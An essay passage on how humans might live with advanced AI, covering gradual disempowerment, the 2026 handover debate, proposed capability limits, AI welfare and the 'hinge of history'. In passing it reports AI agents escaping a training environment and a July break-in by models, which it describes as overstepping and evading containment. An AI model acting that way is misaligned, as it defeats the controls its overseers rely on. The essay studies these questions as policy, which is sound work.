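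We can test whether the assistant is more like a society or a character by making a narrow change to its training. If a car company taught one team of engineers to cut corners, its accountants would probably stay honest, at least for a while. But when researchers trained a model to write insecure code, its behaviour changed on many unrelated subjects, and every copy of that model would have changed in the same way. In this respect, the assistant is more like one character in many places than a society of separate individuals.

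Researchers could test the evolutionary description by looking for firms that descend from other firms. If companies began to copy their AI systems into new firms, and the new firms resembled their parents more than their competitors, that would support Rainey's account. Firms that bought the same assistant from the same supplier would also grow more alike, but without reproducing.

Other disagreements are mostly about words. We couldn't use a record of the assistant's actions to tell Shanahan's role-player from Dennett's believer, because both would send the same emails. Chalmers could agree with Beckmann and Butlin on every fact about what Ana's second model inherited and still disagree with them about whether to count one mind or two.

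The singleton and the society can also be hard to tell apart. Bostrom's singleton may contain many independent agents with their own goals, and Evans and colleagues want their society to have courts and other institutions that check its members' power. The difference would become clear if a powerful member tried to break away, because a singleton could always stop it and a society might not.

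## How would humans live with such entities?

Whether a singularity produced a single ruler or a society of agents, people would have to live alongside the result. At least six relations are possible, and they differ mainly in who makes the decisions and whether people can take them back:

- **Use.** A person sets the task and judges the result.
- **Dependence.** The person still decides but could no longer manage without the entity.
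- **Delegation.** The entity decides, and people can overrule it or take the job back.
- **Subjection.** The entity decides, and people can't overrule it.
- **Partnership.** Both sides contribute to the decision, and either can refuse.
- **Merger.** Person and entity become one agent, so no separate human decision remains.

Most people have several of these relations with the same state. They use its roads, depend on its pensions and leave its defence to others. Human primacy is compatible with use, dependence and delegation, but not with subjection to machines. After a merger, it would be unclear who counted as human.

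### What keeps states and corporations in check

Humans gained partial control over states and corporations, which Runciman calls artificial agents, through constitutions, liability, elections and regulation. Each of these methods relies on something that AI systems may lack.

James Madison, who helped draft the American constitution, doubted in 1788 that "parchment barriers" could restrain people who wanted power. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) uses his question to open an OpenAI blog about how free societies should adapt to AI. Madison proposed dividing power among officials who would have reasons to resist one another. That works only if enough people refuse unlawful orders. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, some of the soldiers he sent to parliament held back, and legislators voted the decree down within hours.

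An army of machines would not refuse orders unless someone had trained it to. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic. This imitates a soldier's refusal to obey, but it doesn't divide power as Madison proposed, because copies of a model share the same faults.

Liability works on corporations because they have assets to lose and managers who want to keep them. An AI that owns nothing has nothing to lose, so courts have looked to the company behind it. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, wrongly told a man that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay. The same approach would work on more capable systems as long as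 a court could trace each one to an owner. Arbel and colleagues use their household AI and its seventeen copies to illustrate how difficult that could be.

Elections let people remove a government without understanding everything it does, but they require a rival who is ready to take over and a loser who leaves. Voters could in principle choose between AI systems similarly, for example by voting every four years on whether to renew an operator's licence. But to replace a system that ran the tax office, the power grid and the army, they would need another that could run all three, and a way to switch the old one off.

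Regulation relies on inspectors who understand what they inspect. The American aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes. But after the second crash, regulators around the world grounded every plane of that model within days. Similarly, an AI developer can withdraw a faulty model everywhere at once, except for copies that other people have already downloaded.

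Regulators could use AI to keep up with AI. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, Broughel (2026) warns that if agencies' incentives stay the same, the extra capacity from AI may produce better-looking justifications instead of better decisions. Nick Caputo, whose optimism Broughel was criticising, agreed that agencies need the right incentives.

### Gradual disempowerment

All four devices depend on people in a further way, because institutions that need people have a reason to treat them well. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could remove that reason without any sudden takeover. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

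1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they run on human work and thought. States also need people's taxes and at least their passive consent.
2. AI offers a cheaper or better substitute for more and more of what people contribute. Organisations that don't adopt it fall behind those that do.
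3. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to serve them. People also lose ways of applying pressure, since a strike achieves nothing if machines can do the work.
4. Losses in one area spread to others. Firms that employ hardly anyone can use their wealth to influence laws, and governments and media can then make the change seem natural.
5. Eventually people may be unable to reverse the process, even though no AI ever set out to take power.

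Schooling shows how institutions and people depend on each other. American public schools spend about $200,000 on each child over thirteen years. Someone who earns $60,000 a year and pays a quarter of it in tax contributes $600,000 over a 40-year career, ignoring interest and inflation. If competition from AI pushed that wage down to $16,000, the same tax rate would bring in $160,000, less than the schooling cost. The government could still fund schools by taxing the machines, but it would do so out of goodwill or because voters insisted.

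Countries that live on oil are a partial precedent. A government that gets its money from oil needs its citizens' taxes less, and many such governments are autocratic. Norway is an exception, probably because it was a stable democracy long before it found oil in 1969. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on taxes. But Norway still needs its people as workers, soldiers and officials, while Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which governments need people less in all these roles, and as taxpayers, at the same time.

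Pensioners are a better counterexample. They do little paid work, yet governments in rich countries spend heavily on them and fear their votes. People can therefore keep political power after they stop being economically useful, at least when everyone else expects to be old one day. Nobody knows whether they would keep it if almost everyone did as little paid work as pensioners do.

Other critics doubt that humans would lose power. If AI systems do what their owners want, influence would pass from workers to owners, which might be very unjust but would not disempower humanity. Owners could also ask their AIs to warn them if they were losing control. Defenders of the argument reply that competition would leave owners in control in name only. An owner who took a week to review a plan would lose to one who approved everything within seconds, and a warning doesn't help someone who can't slow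 down without going out of business. This reply is convincing for firms in fierce competition but weaker for governments, which can set the same speed limit for every firm in a country.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario, and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI will progress without interruption while people lose influence. The assumption is questionable because mass unemployment would reduce sales and tax revenue and might bring unrest, any of which could slow AI development. But Kulveit and colleagues maintain that people could lose their influence without any single transformative advance. Step 2 requires firms to adopt AI widely, and they could keep doing so for years after progress in the laboratories had slowed.

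The remedy depends on which loss matters most. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a pathway in which people lose their jobs and then can't afford to live. Much of managing that risk is meeting their needs, which a guaranteed income would do. It wouldn't restore their influence, because whoever paid the income could also cut it.

### How people live with AI now

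In 2026, most people relate to AI by using it. OpenAI reported in February that ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users. In a 2025 study of ChatGPT conversations, economists and OpenAI staff found that writing made up about 40 per cent of work-related messages, and that two-thirds of writing requests asked the model to change text the user had supplied. Some people now leave all the writing to AI. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, describes sitting through a talk in which Claude had obviously written every slide. Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

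People can become dependent on AI when their own skills fade. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* followed doctors at four Polish centres who had begun to use AI to spot growths in the bowel. The doctors found a growth in 28 per cent of examinations before the AI arrived, and in 22 per cent of those they later did without it. The researchers did not assign doctors to the AI at random, so something else, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the fall.

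Competition can also make people dependent. *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that programmers who refuse AI tools will lose their jobs to colleagues who accept them, so the market already penalizes opting out. O'Shei gives no figures, and "fired" is probably too strong for most workplaces. But his point explains how people can be free to refuse a technology and still rarely do so.

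Delegation goes further, because the AI acts while its user is doing something else. In an experiment Anthropic published in 2026, Claude bought and sold belongings on behalf of 69 employees and negotiated every price. The agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total. People whose agent ran on a stronger model got better deals, but those with the weaker model did not notice that they were worse off. People who can't tell how well an agent is doing have little reason to overrule it, even if they are fully entitled to.

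People also use agents to write to governments. *The Economist* warned in August that British citizens were using AI to file so many appeals and complaints that they could overwhelm the state. Farrell (2026), in *The downside of robot solutionism*, mocks the article by comparing its approach to that of a comic-book genius who solves complex problems in even more complicated ways. If officials also use AI to reply, AI will write both sides of the dispute over whether a person gets a benefit. The citizen might still gain from this, since a good appeal no longer takes a lawyer or a week of free time.

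People have already been subject to automated decisions that they could not overrule by themselves. From 2016 an Australian scheme called Robodebt spread welfare recipients' yearly income evenly over the year, compared the result with what they had reported, and billed them for the difference. The method was unlawful and wrongly charged more than 400,000 people. Court cases ended it after about four years, and the government repaid the money. The software only did arithmetic, and ministers could have stopped it at any time, so people were subject to the state rather than to a machine. The case still shows that a bad automated decision can last for years when the people it harms have little power.

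Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, recommends partnership between people and AI. According to Harvard's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), he thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years and that separating AI from people makes it dangerous and unproductive. The Berkman Klein Center's *How to be the Superintelligence You've Been Waiting For* lists religions, corporations, markets and democracies as his examples. He wants engineers to design machines and social institutions together, so that people and AI form a collective that understands itself.

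The evidence on whether such partnerships work is mixed. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together helped when the person was better than the AI at the task, and hurt when the AI was better. As AI improves, a human partner will improve the result in fewer tasks, and the argument for keeping one would then have to be about who ought to decide.

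Merging with such entities remains the rarest way of living with them. By early 2026, Musk's company Neuralink had put implants into the brains of about 20 people, mainly so that paralysed patients could control a computer by thought. The implant uses brain signals to move a cursor but doesn't think for the patient, so it is closer to a computer mouse than to a merger of human and machine minds.

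### Should people hand over the decisions?

In November 2026, the leaders of the main AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever hand decisions over to superintelligent AI. The argument had been building for weeks. In October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard against what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. He called it a consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," not because everyone welcomes it (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

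In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes meeting many people in San Francisco who regard rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. She quotes Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction, and humanity's, once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent, what democracy would mean afterwards, and when most of humanity would have agreed to such rule. Michael Parekh, a technology writer, prefers billions of AIs that work for eight billion people to one or two that run everything.

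On 25 November the dispute reached the companies' chief executives. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The argument is that once an AI can demonstrably prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational or even unethical. The usual comparison is with self-driving cars, which people should prefer once there is statistical evidence that they are safer.

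Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases, and had suggested in a 2024 essay that AI systems might one day distribute resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in people. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

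Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing government to AI "a terrible idea" and distinguished it from letting AI complete a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thought automating more tasks would save many lives, but that society might need to limit how independently AI builds the next AI, and to slow some deployments so that people could adjust to losing jobs. Axios stood by its report, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

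The rivals' stated positions were close to Amodei's. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future and, like Amodei, called a gradual handover a terrible idea. Amodei accused unnamed competitors of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, sided with Amodei on this.

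Amodei's distinction is useful because better performance settles only some questions. Nearly everyone wants fewer road deaths, so showing that an AI driver causes fewer mostly settles whether to use it. But even perfect predictions of a tax's effects would not establish who ought to pay it. Supporters of a handover can answer that a superintelligence might also judge people's values better than politicians do. Even then, people would be ruled without their consent if they had not chosen the superintelligence and could not remove it.

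The distinction is harder to apply to decisions such as setting an interest rate, granting bail or choosing a military target, which are tasks with a clear end but also part of governing. A country could hand over many such tasks, each for a good reason, and find that it had handed over its government. Kulveit and colleagues fear this process, and Amodei's rule would not stop it unless people kept the ability to take each task back, which would require practice. A commenter on *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that keeping human institutions in place is probably not enough, because they may weaken from disuse, as the Polish doctors' skills may have done.

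Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with everything Amodei has said in public. Mowshowitz objects instead that no company has a workable alternative to a handover. He thinks every alternative he knows of is worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence at all.

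### The proposal for evolving limits

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* offered an alternative. Signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, it proposes that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The concern extends beyond hostile machines, because even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

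To measure capability, the proposal suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, up to pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model assigns three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

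Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to dispute once everyone uses the same text. But it has no natural human level on which to base a limit "relative to people". Redwood Research found in 2022 that even small language models were better than people at predicting the next word, when those models could do little else. Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model can do with tools or in a team of agents, and the models that escaped in July did their damage by taking actions.

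Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI's proposal doesn't say what the first limit would be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't. It says only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Downes is right if each company judges its own safeguards, but too harsh if someone else judges them, because a limit that changes only in response to evidence still restricts the companies.

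OpenAI said that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed training environment, and that the pause hurt it competitively. This is some evidence that a company can stop for a while. OpenAI gives the competitive harm as its reason for wanting shared rules, since a cautious company that stops alone falls behind.

### What people might owe AI systems

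If AI systems have interests too, people may wrong them by using, copying and deleting them. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by the philosophers Robert Long and Jeff Sebo and their colleagues, makes the best-known case for this concern. It argues that a being deserves moral consideration if it is conscious or, perhaps, if it is an agent with aims of its own, and that there is a realistic chance that some AI systems will soon meet one of these conditions. It concludes that companies should start to assess their systems and prepare policies. It does not assume that any present model can suffer.

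In *The Moral Circle* (2025), Sebo adds that people should give some weight to a being's interests even if the chance that it matters is as low as one in ten thousand. If a company ran a billion copies of a model, each with that chance of mattering, the expected number that mattered would be 100,000. Critics can reply that a rule this sensitive lets very uncertain guesses outweigh the needs of people who certainly exist. Sebo's threshold is easier to accept as a reason for cheap precautions than for expensive ones.

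How humans would live with such entities depends largely on whether a computer could be conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in 2025 and 2026 that consciousness probably depends on being alive, because brains are part of bodies that constantly work to keep themselves going. On his view, simulating a brain would not make a computer conscious, just as simulating a storm does not make anything wet. Chalmers's thought experiment about replacing neurons with chips suggests that a computer could be conscious. Neither side has an experiment that could settle the question.

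Asking the systems whether they feel anything doesn't help much, since they learned to talk about feelings from human writing. Researchers at Anthropic partly got round this in 2025. They inserted the internal pattern for a concept into Claude's processing and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, before the concept had affected any text the model could have read back. This shows that some of a model's reports about itself are caused by the internal states they describe, but not that the model feels anything.

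Jonathan Birch warns in *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025) that millions of users will wrongly believe a chatbot is a conscious friend. He also warns that AI might have a form of consciousness so unlike ours that people fail to recognise it. Efforts to prevent one of these mistakes can encourage the other.

Suleyman worries far more about misplaced sympathy. In an August 2025 essay, he called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous", because people who think their AI is conscious will campaign for its rights and lose touch with reality. He wants companies to build AI that doesn't seem conscious. This would protect users from confusion but also remove signs that might matter if he were wrong. Anthropic has instead taken some inexpensive precautions. Since August 2025 it has let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, and it has promised to keep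 the weights of the models it has released.

The law can treat something as a person even if nobody thinks it can suffer. Companies have been legal persons for centuries, and New Zealand gave that status to the Whanganui River in 2017. Legislators disagree about whether to extend it to AI. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from owning property or managing a company. A bill in Argentina, by contrast, would allow companies run entirely by AI agents.

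In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that giving AIs some rights would make humans safer. They argue that people and powerful AIs with different goals would each have reason to attack first. Suppose each side gets 3 points from peace, 4 from attacking a peaceful opponent, 1 from open conflict and 0 from being peaceful while under attack. Attacking gives a higher score whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1. If AIs could own property and enforce contracts, peace would also bring trade. Trade worth 2 points to each side would raise the value of peace to 5, and each side would then prefer peace as long as it expected the other to stay peaceful.

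This assumes that the AI gains more from trading with people than from replacing them, which may stop being true as the AI improves. AIs that could own property might also become rich, and the more of the economy they owned, the less its institutions would depend on people. A policy meant to prevent a war could therefore speed up the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

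Giving AIs political rights would be even riskier. A human population takes decades to double, but a company with enough computers can double the number of its AIs in an afternoon. If each copy had a vote, whoever owned the most computers could win any election. Long, Sebo and their colleagues do not ask for political rights for AIs, and a system could have a claim not to suffer without also having a claim to take part in government.

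## What would a past singularity change about the present?

People who say that a singularity has already happened, or has begun, usually draw a conclusion about what comes next. Some conclude that humanity will survive the next one, and some that there won't be a next one. Others conclude that nobody can stop the present one, or that people alive today have unusual power over the future. None of these conclusions follows from the claim about the past alone.

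### "We survived the last one"

If the Industrial Revolution was a singularity, humanity came through it richer, healthier and far more numerous. That is reassuring about AI only if AI is the same kind of event, and even then there are very few past cases to judge from. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of another success after n successes and no failures at (n + 1)/(n + 2). If farming and industry count as two successes, the rule gives a 75 per cent chance that AI will be a third and a 25 per cent chance of disaster.

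AI may also differ from the earlier transitions, which took centuries or longer and in which people supplied every new idea. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) cites an estimate by his fellow Oxford philosopher Toby Ord that humanity has about a one in six chance of dying out or permanently losing its prospects this century. Ord attributed almost two-thirds of that risk to superintelligence with the wrong goals. His figures are personal judgements, but steam engines posed no such danger. According to the Chinese technology outlet APPSO, Altman said in December 2026 that faster discovery had made history an unreliable guide. If so, the good outcome of the nineteenth century offers little reassurance about AI.

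If the Industrial Revolution was a singularity, it went badly for many people. A baby born in Liverpool in 1841 could expect to live about 26 years, compared with 45 in mostly rural Surrey. The economic historian Robert Allen found that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Wages caught up later in the century, too late for two generations of workers. The cotton mills bought much of their cotton from the American South, and the number of enslaved people in the United States grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860.

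We survived industrialisation, but some of the harm it caused is still growing, so we don't yet know its full extent. For example, industrialisation caused most of global warming. In *The Singularity in the 1790s*, an essay published by boundary 2 online, Galluzzo blames climate change entirely on industrial capitalism and its need for growth. That is too strong, since the Soviet Union also burned enormous amounts of coal.

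Survivorship bias weakens the argument further, because anyone who looks back on past transitions belongs to a civilisation that survived them. Suppose two theories seem equally likely at first. One gives a civilisation a 99 per cent chance of surviving each transition, and the other gives it a 50 per cent chance. Taken at face value, two survivals raise the probability of the first theory to about 80 per cent. But if a failure would have left nobody to look back, everyone who does will find two survivals whichever theory is true, so the probability stays at 50 per cent.

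Philosophers disagree about this correction. The self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses with more observers, cancels it, because safer transitions leave more people to look back. The correction matters only for disasters that leave no witnesses. Industrialisation probably never came close to killing everyone, so we can learn more from its record about poverty and war than about extinction.

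The past does support the more modest hope that civilisation could recover from a collapse. MacAskill notes that people invented farming independently in several places, and that farming societies took only thousands of years to industrialise. Fuel need not be an obstacle, since one American coal mine still holds more recoverable coal than the world burned between 1770 and 1830. But recovery requires people who are free to rebuild, and a hostile superintelligence might not leave any.

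### "So there won't be another"

A past singularity would not rule out a future one, though a reader might infer that from Shalizi's question of why science fiction keeps placing "a pale mirage" of the singularity in the future when the real one is visible in the past. Farming had already transformed human life by 1700, and industrialization then transformed it again.

A past singularity rules out a future one only if it was of a kind that can't be repeated. Human primacy, for example, can't end twice unless people regain it in between. But those who place the singularity in the nineteenth century describe a break in growth and ways of life, which can recur. An intelligence explosion also remains possible, because no machine of that century designed its successor.

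Economic growth must slow down at some point, though it could speed up first. MacAskill calculates that if the world economy grew by just 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, it would end up producing 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy.

### "It's under way, so nobody can stop it"

World population growth had been accelerating for centuries when von Foerster and his colleagues published their curve, yet the acceleration ended within a decade or so. A process that is well under way can therefore still stop. Calling such a process unstoppable is a prediction about what people will do, and believing that prediction can help make it true, because a government that thinks limits are futile won't try to impose any.

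Fatalists have a better argument from competition, since a company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, and countries fear the same. But this shows only that pausing alone is a disadvantage. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman wants AI companies to agree on common limits to how fast AI can improve itself. He had said in September that safety, not business pressure, must set his company's pace, according to *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (Fortune, 2026). Whether rivals would keep such an agreement is uncertain, and depends on politics rather than on a law of technology.

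Many choices would remain even if nobody could stop the process. Britain didn't stop industrialising in 1833, but in that year Parliament barred children under nine from most textile mills and appointed inspectors to enforce the ban. In 2026, people were making similar choices about AI:

- **Whether to release a model.** In April, Anthropic held back its model Mythos because people could have used it to get past security protections across the internet. By June it had made an equally powerful model available to some customers, so the delay was real but short.
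- **Who checks it first.** In June, President Trump signed an order asking companies to let the federal government evaluate models before wider release. Zahn reports that Amodei wanted the government to have a narrow power to block unsafe ones. A company can refuse a request but not a legal ban.
- **How to prepare.** After unreleased models found mathematical weaknesses in existing encryption, eight technology companies moved up their deadlines for adopting stronger methods to the first half of 2027, according to APPSO.

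Fatalism can also hide who is responsible. In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, Riemer and Peter (2026) object to describing July's break-in as an agent "going rogue", because the phrase shifts blame from the engineers who built a faulty test environment to the technology. Describing the singularity as beyond human control, like the weather, similarly excuses the people whose decisions drive it.

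### "We live at the hinge of history"

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011, "We live during the hinge of history." He thought humanity was gaining unprecedented powers and, if it used them wisely for a few centuries, would survive its most dangerous period and could spread through the galaxy. MacAskill describes two views that would support Parfit's claim. On one, new weapons have created an unusually high but temporary risk of extinction. On the other, a technology such as superintelligence will soon let whoever controls it lock in their values permanently.

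MacAskill measures how influential a time is by how much good a person could expect to do by spending a given amount of money or effort directly at that time, rather than investing it. This matters to people who want to help future generations, because they have to choose between spending now and investing. Money that earns 5 per cent a year grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so it may be better to invest it for later generations to spend. Spending it now makes sense only if today's opportunities are exceptionally good.

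MacAskill gives two arguments against the view that we live at the hinge of history. The first is about base rates. If humanity settles even a small part of the galaxy, a trillion trillion people may still be to come. Before we look at any evidence, the chance that we are among the million most influential people is one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt a royal flush three times in a row. Even with only a hundred trillion people to come, the chance is one in a hundred million. To raise that to one in ten, we would need evidence about ten million times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. He notes that a statistically significant result in a typical medical trial is about three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false.

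He adds that we should suspect our own reasoning when it puts us at the centre of history. In the third century BC, the Chinese minister Li Si urged his king to conquer the rival states at once, calling the opportunity "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The king unified China, but his dynasty fell about fifteen years later.

MacAskill's second argument is that influence has grown with knowledge. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and did not know how to prevent an asteroid impact. That person would have done better to pass money on to us, and by the same reasoning we should pass it on to people who will know more than we do.

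Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that the first argument addresses a different claim from Parfit's. MacAskill assumes that humanity will have an enormous future, whereas Parfit called this time decisive because humanity might not survive it. If extinction is possible, we have to average the probability over short futures as well as long ones.

| Assumption about the future | Chance of being among the million most influential people |
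|---|---|
| A trillion trillion people to come | 1 in a million trillion |
| A hundred trillion people to come | 1 in 100 million |
| A 10% chance that today's 7.7 billion people are the last | At least 1 in 77,000 |

The last row assumes a 10 per cent chance that today's people are the last. If they are, one in 7,700 of them is among the top million. That gives each person a chance of about one in 77,000, which is still small but more than ten trillion times the figure in the first row. The change is even greater for whole generations. If there is a 10 per cent chance that ours is the last, there is at least a 10 per cent chance that it is the most influential of all generations from ours onward, because it would have no successors.

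Mogensen also finds the second argument unclear about what counts as investing. MacAskill treats recruiting more altruists as an investment but seems to treat changing a society's values as direct spending. If every attempt to shape the distant future counted as investment, people in the past would by definition have had little influence, however much they affected us.

MacAskill accepts that the present is unusual. He considers rapid growth the best argument that we live at the hinge of history, because a society that invents quickly is more likely to come across a decisive technology. But growth may stay rapid for centuries, so the argument doesn't single out our own lifetimes.

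### If the decisive change lies in the past

A time can be pivotal without being influential in MacAskill's sense, if the people alive then can't know what depends on their choices. A British mill owner who switched from water power to coal in 1800 helped set the course of the climate, but nobody then knew that burning coal would warm the planet. The nineteenth century could therefore have been the pivotal period even though people today, who understand its effects, can do more good with the same money.

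Ord proposed a different starting probability that gives earlier people a better chance of being the most influential. One of MacAskill's objections is that anyone using this method would have expected the most influential people to have lived already. Someone who thinks the decisive change came in the nineteenth century could accept that prediction.

A past hinge would reduce our influence only if it had fixed the future, and there is little sign so far that it did. European empires looked permanent in 1900, but most of their colonies were independent by 1980. Mogensen points out that our choices should depend on how our influence compares with that of people still to come, since we can't send money back to 1800. According to the EA Forum's *Hinge of history*, the hinge of history hypothesis may determine which causes to put first and whether to give now or invest.

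The belief is also politically risky. Luke Kemp, who studies how societies collapse, warns in *Are we living at hinge of history* (2020) that states have long responded to threats with draconian measures, and that greater threats have brought harsher emergency powers. Some researchers have suggested that preventing catastrophe might require constant surveillance of everyone on Earth. If there is a large chance that this century is not the hinge, people could give up their freedom for very little.

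### Why the date may come later

Hegel wrote in 1820 that the owl of Minerva, the Roman goddess of wisdom, begins its flight only at dusk, meaning that philosophy understands an age only when it is ending. Shalizi used the image to explain why people overlook the singularity in their past. In his version, it is still late afternoon and we are "fitfully dreaming of the half-glimpsed events of the day". We have seen the transformation but not yet understood it, so we imagine it is still to come.

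The Industrial Revolution got its name in roughly this way. A few French writers and Friedrich Engels used the phrase in the first half of the nineteenth century, but it became standard in English only after the lectures of Arnold Toynbee, an Oxford historian, appeared in 1884. His account began in 1760, more than 120 years earlier. Historians were still revising the story in the 1980s, when Nicholas Crafts cut the estimate of British economic growth in the last two decades of the eighteenth century from about 2 per cent a year to 1.3, which made the change look much more gradual.

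Some of the best thinkers of the time missed the change. In the 1790s debate that Galluzzo treats as a prehistory of the singularity, William Godwin hoped that reason would one day free people from toil and perhaps from death. Thomas Malthus answered in 1798 that population growth would always keep most people poor. That had been true for almost all of history, but it was about to stop being true in Britain, where he lived.

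Other people noticed the upheaval long before it had a standard name. Phillip Stephens, in *The Technological Singularity: An Ideological Critique* (2015), quotes Marx and Engels's 1848 description of the constant disturbance of social life under capitalism, in which "All that is solid melts into air". Contemporaries could not know whether the change would last or what it would lead to.

The larger a change in growth, the sooner it can be confirmed. If average annual growth rose from 1 per cent to 2, and growth normally varied by about 3 percentage points from year to year, it would take about 36 years for the new average to stand out clearly from chance. If growth jumped from 2 per cent to Nordhaus's threshold of 20, a single year would be enough. Hegel's idea that we understand an era only as it ends could therefore explain why people missed a slow singularity, but it doesn't explain well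 how they could have missed a sudden one.

The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, published a reply to Shalizi arguing that a singularity people can overlook or debate is not the one its believers hope for: "The unrecognized eschaton is no eschaton at all." "Eschaton" is the theological word for the end of the world. The reply is right about the believers' hopes, but a change can transform the world without fulfilling them.

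### Who benefits from saying it

The cultural critic Steven Shaviro thinks the idea of the singularity really describes the present. According to Strange Horizons, a science-fiction magazine, his essay *The Singularity Is Here* (2009) calls it "a fantasy of finance capital", in which everyone gets abundance without social or political change. Cunliffe, in *'Red Planets' by Mark Bould and China Miéville (eds)*, a review of the book containing the essay, explains that capital is a relation between people that none of them consciously controls, and that the story of the singularity turns this relation into a machine that nobody controls.

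Stephens supports Shaviro with details from Kurzweil's book. Kurzweil predicts a rupture in human history but still expects intellectual property and business models to survive it. Steinhoff and Kjøsen find the same assumption among other radical believers in enhancing humanity through technology. The criticism is fair, because anyone who predicts that everything except ownership will change should explain why ownership won't.

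Canavan (2015), in *Capital as Artificial Intelligence*, finds a similar pattern in fiction. In a 1967 episode of *Star Trek*, a computer provides a planet with food, good weather and health, and Captain Kirk destroys the computer in the name of freedom. The episode was an attack on Soviet planning. Canavan points out that no individual controls a free market either, yet its defenders count this as a strength. Davis (2021), in *Whose Singularity?*, addresses AI more directly, arguing that people's growing reliance on it ties social life to power relations that favour large corporations.

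These readings may explain why the singularity appeals to people, but they don't show whether one has happened. Having a motive to believe a claim doesn't make it false. Thelot overlooks this in *The AI Apocalypse* when arguing that warnings about AI resemble old prophecies of doom and so matter more as signs of ancient fears than for policy. People also feared plague in ancient times, and those fears were justified. Shaviro's suggestion that abundance won't reach everyone without political change is testable, though, and British wages before 1840 support it.

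Critics also make the simpler complaint that company leaders' claims are marketing. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says that many of Altman's statements sound more like "hustles" or "pitches" than serious thought about the future. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some people called the July break-in a marketing stunt. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer" but treats his essay as a serious attempt to inform as well as persuade.

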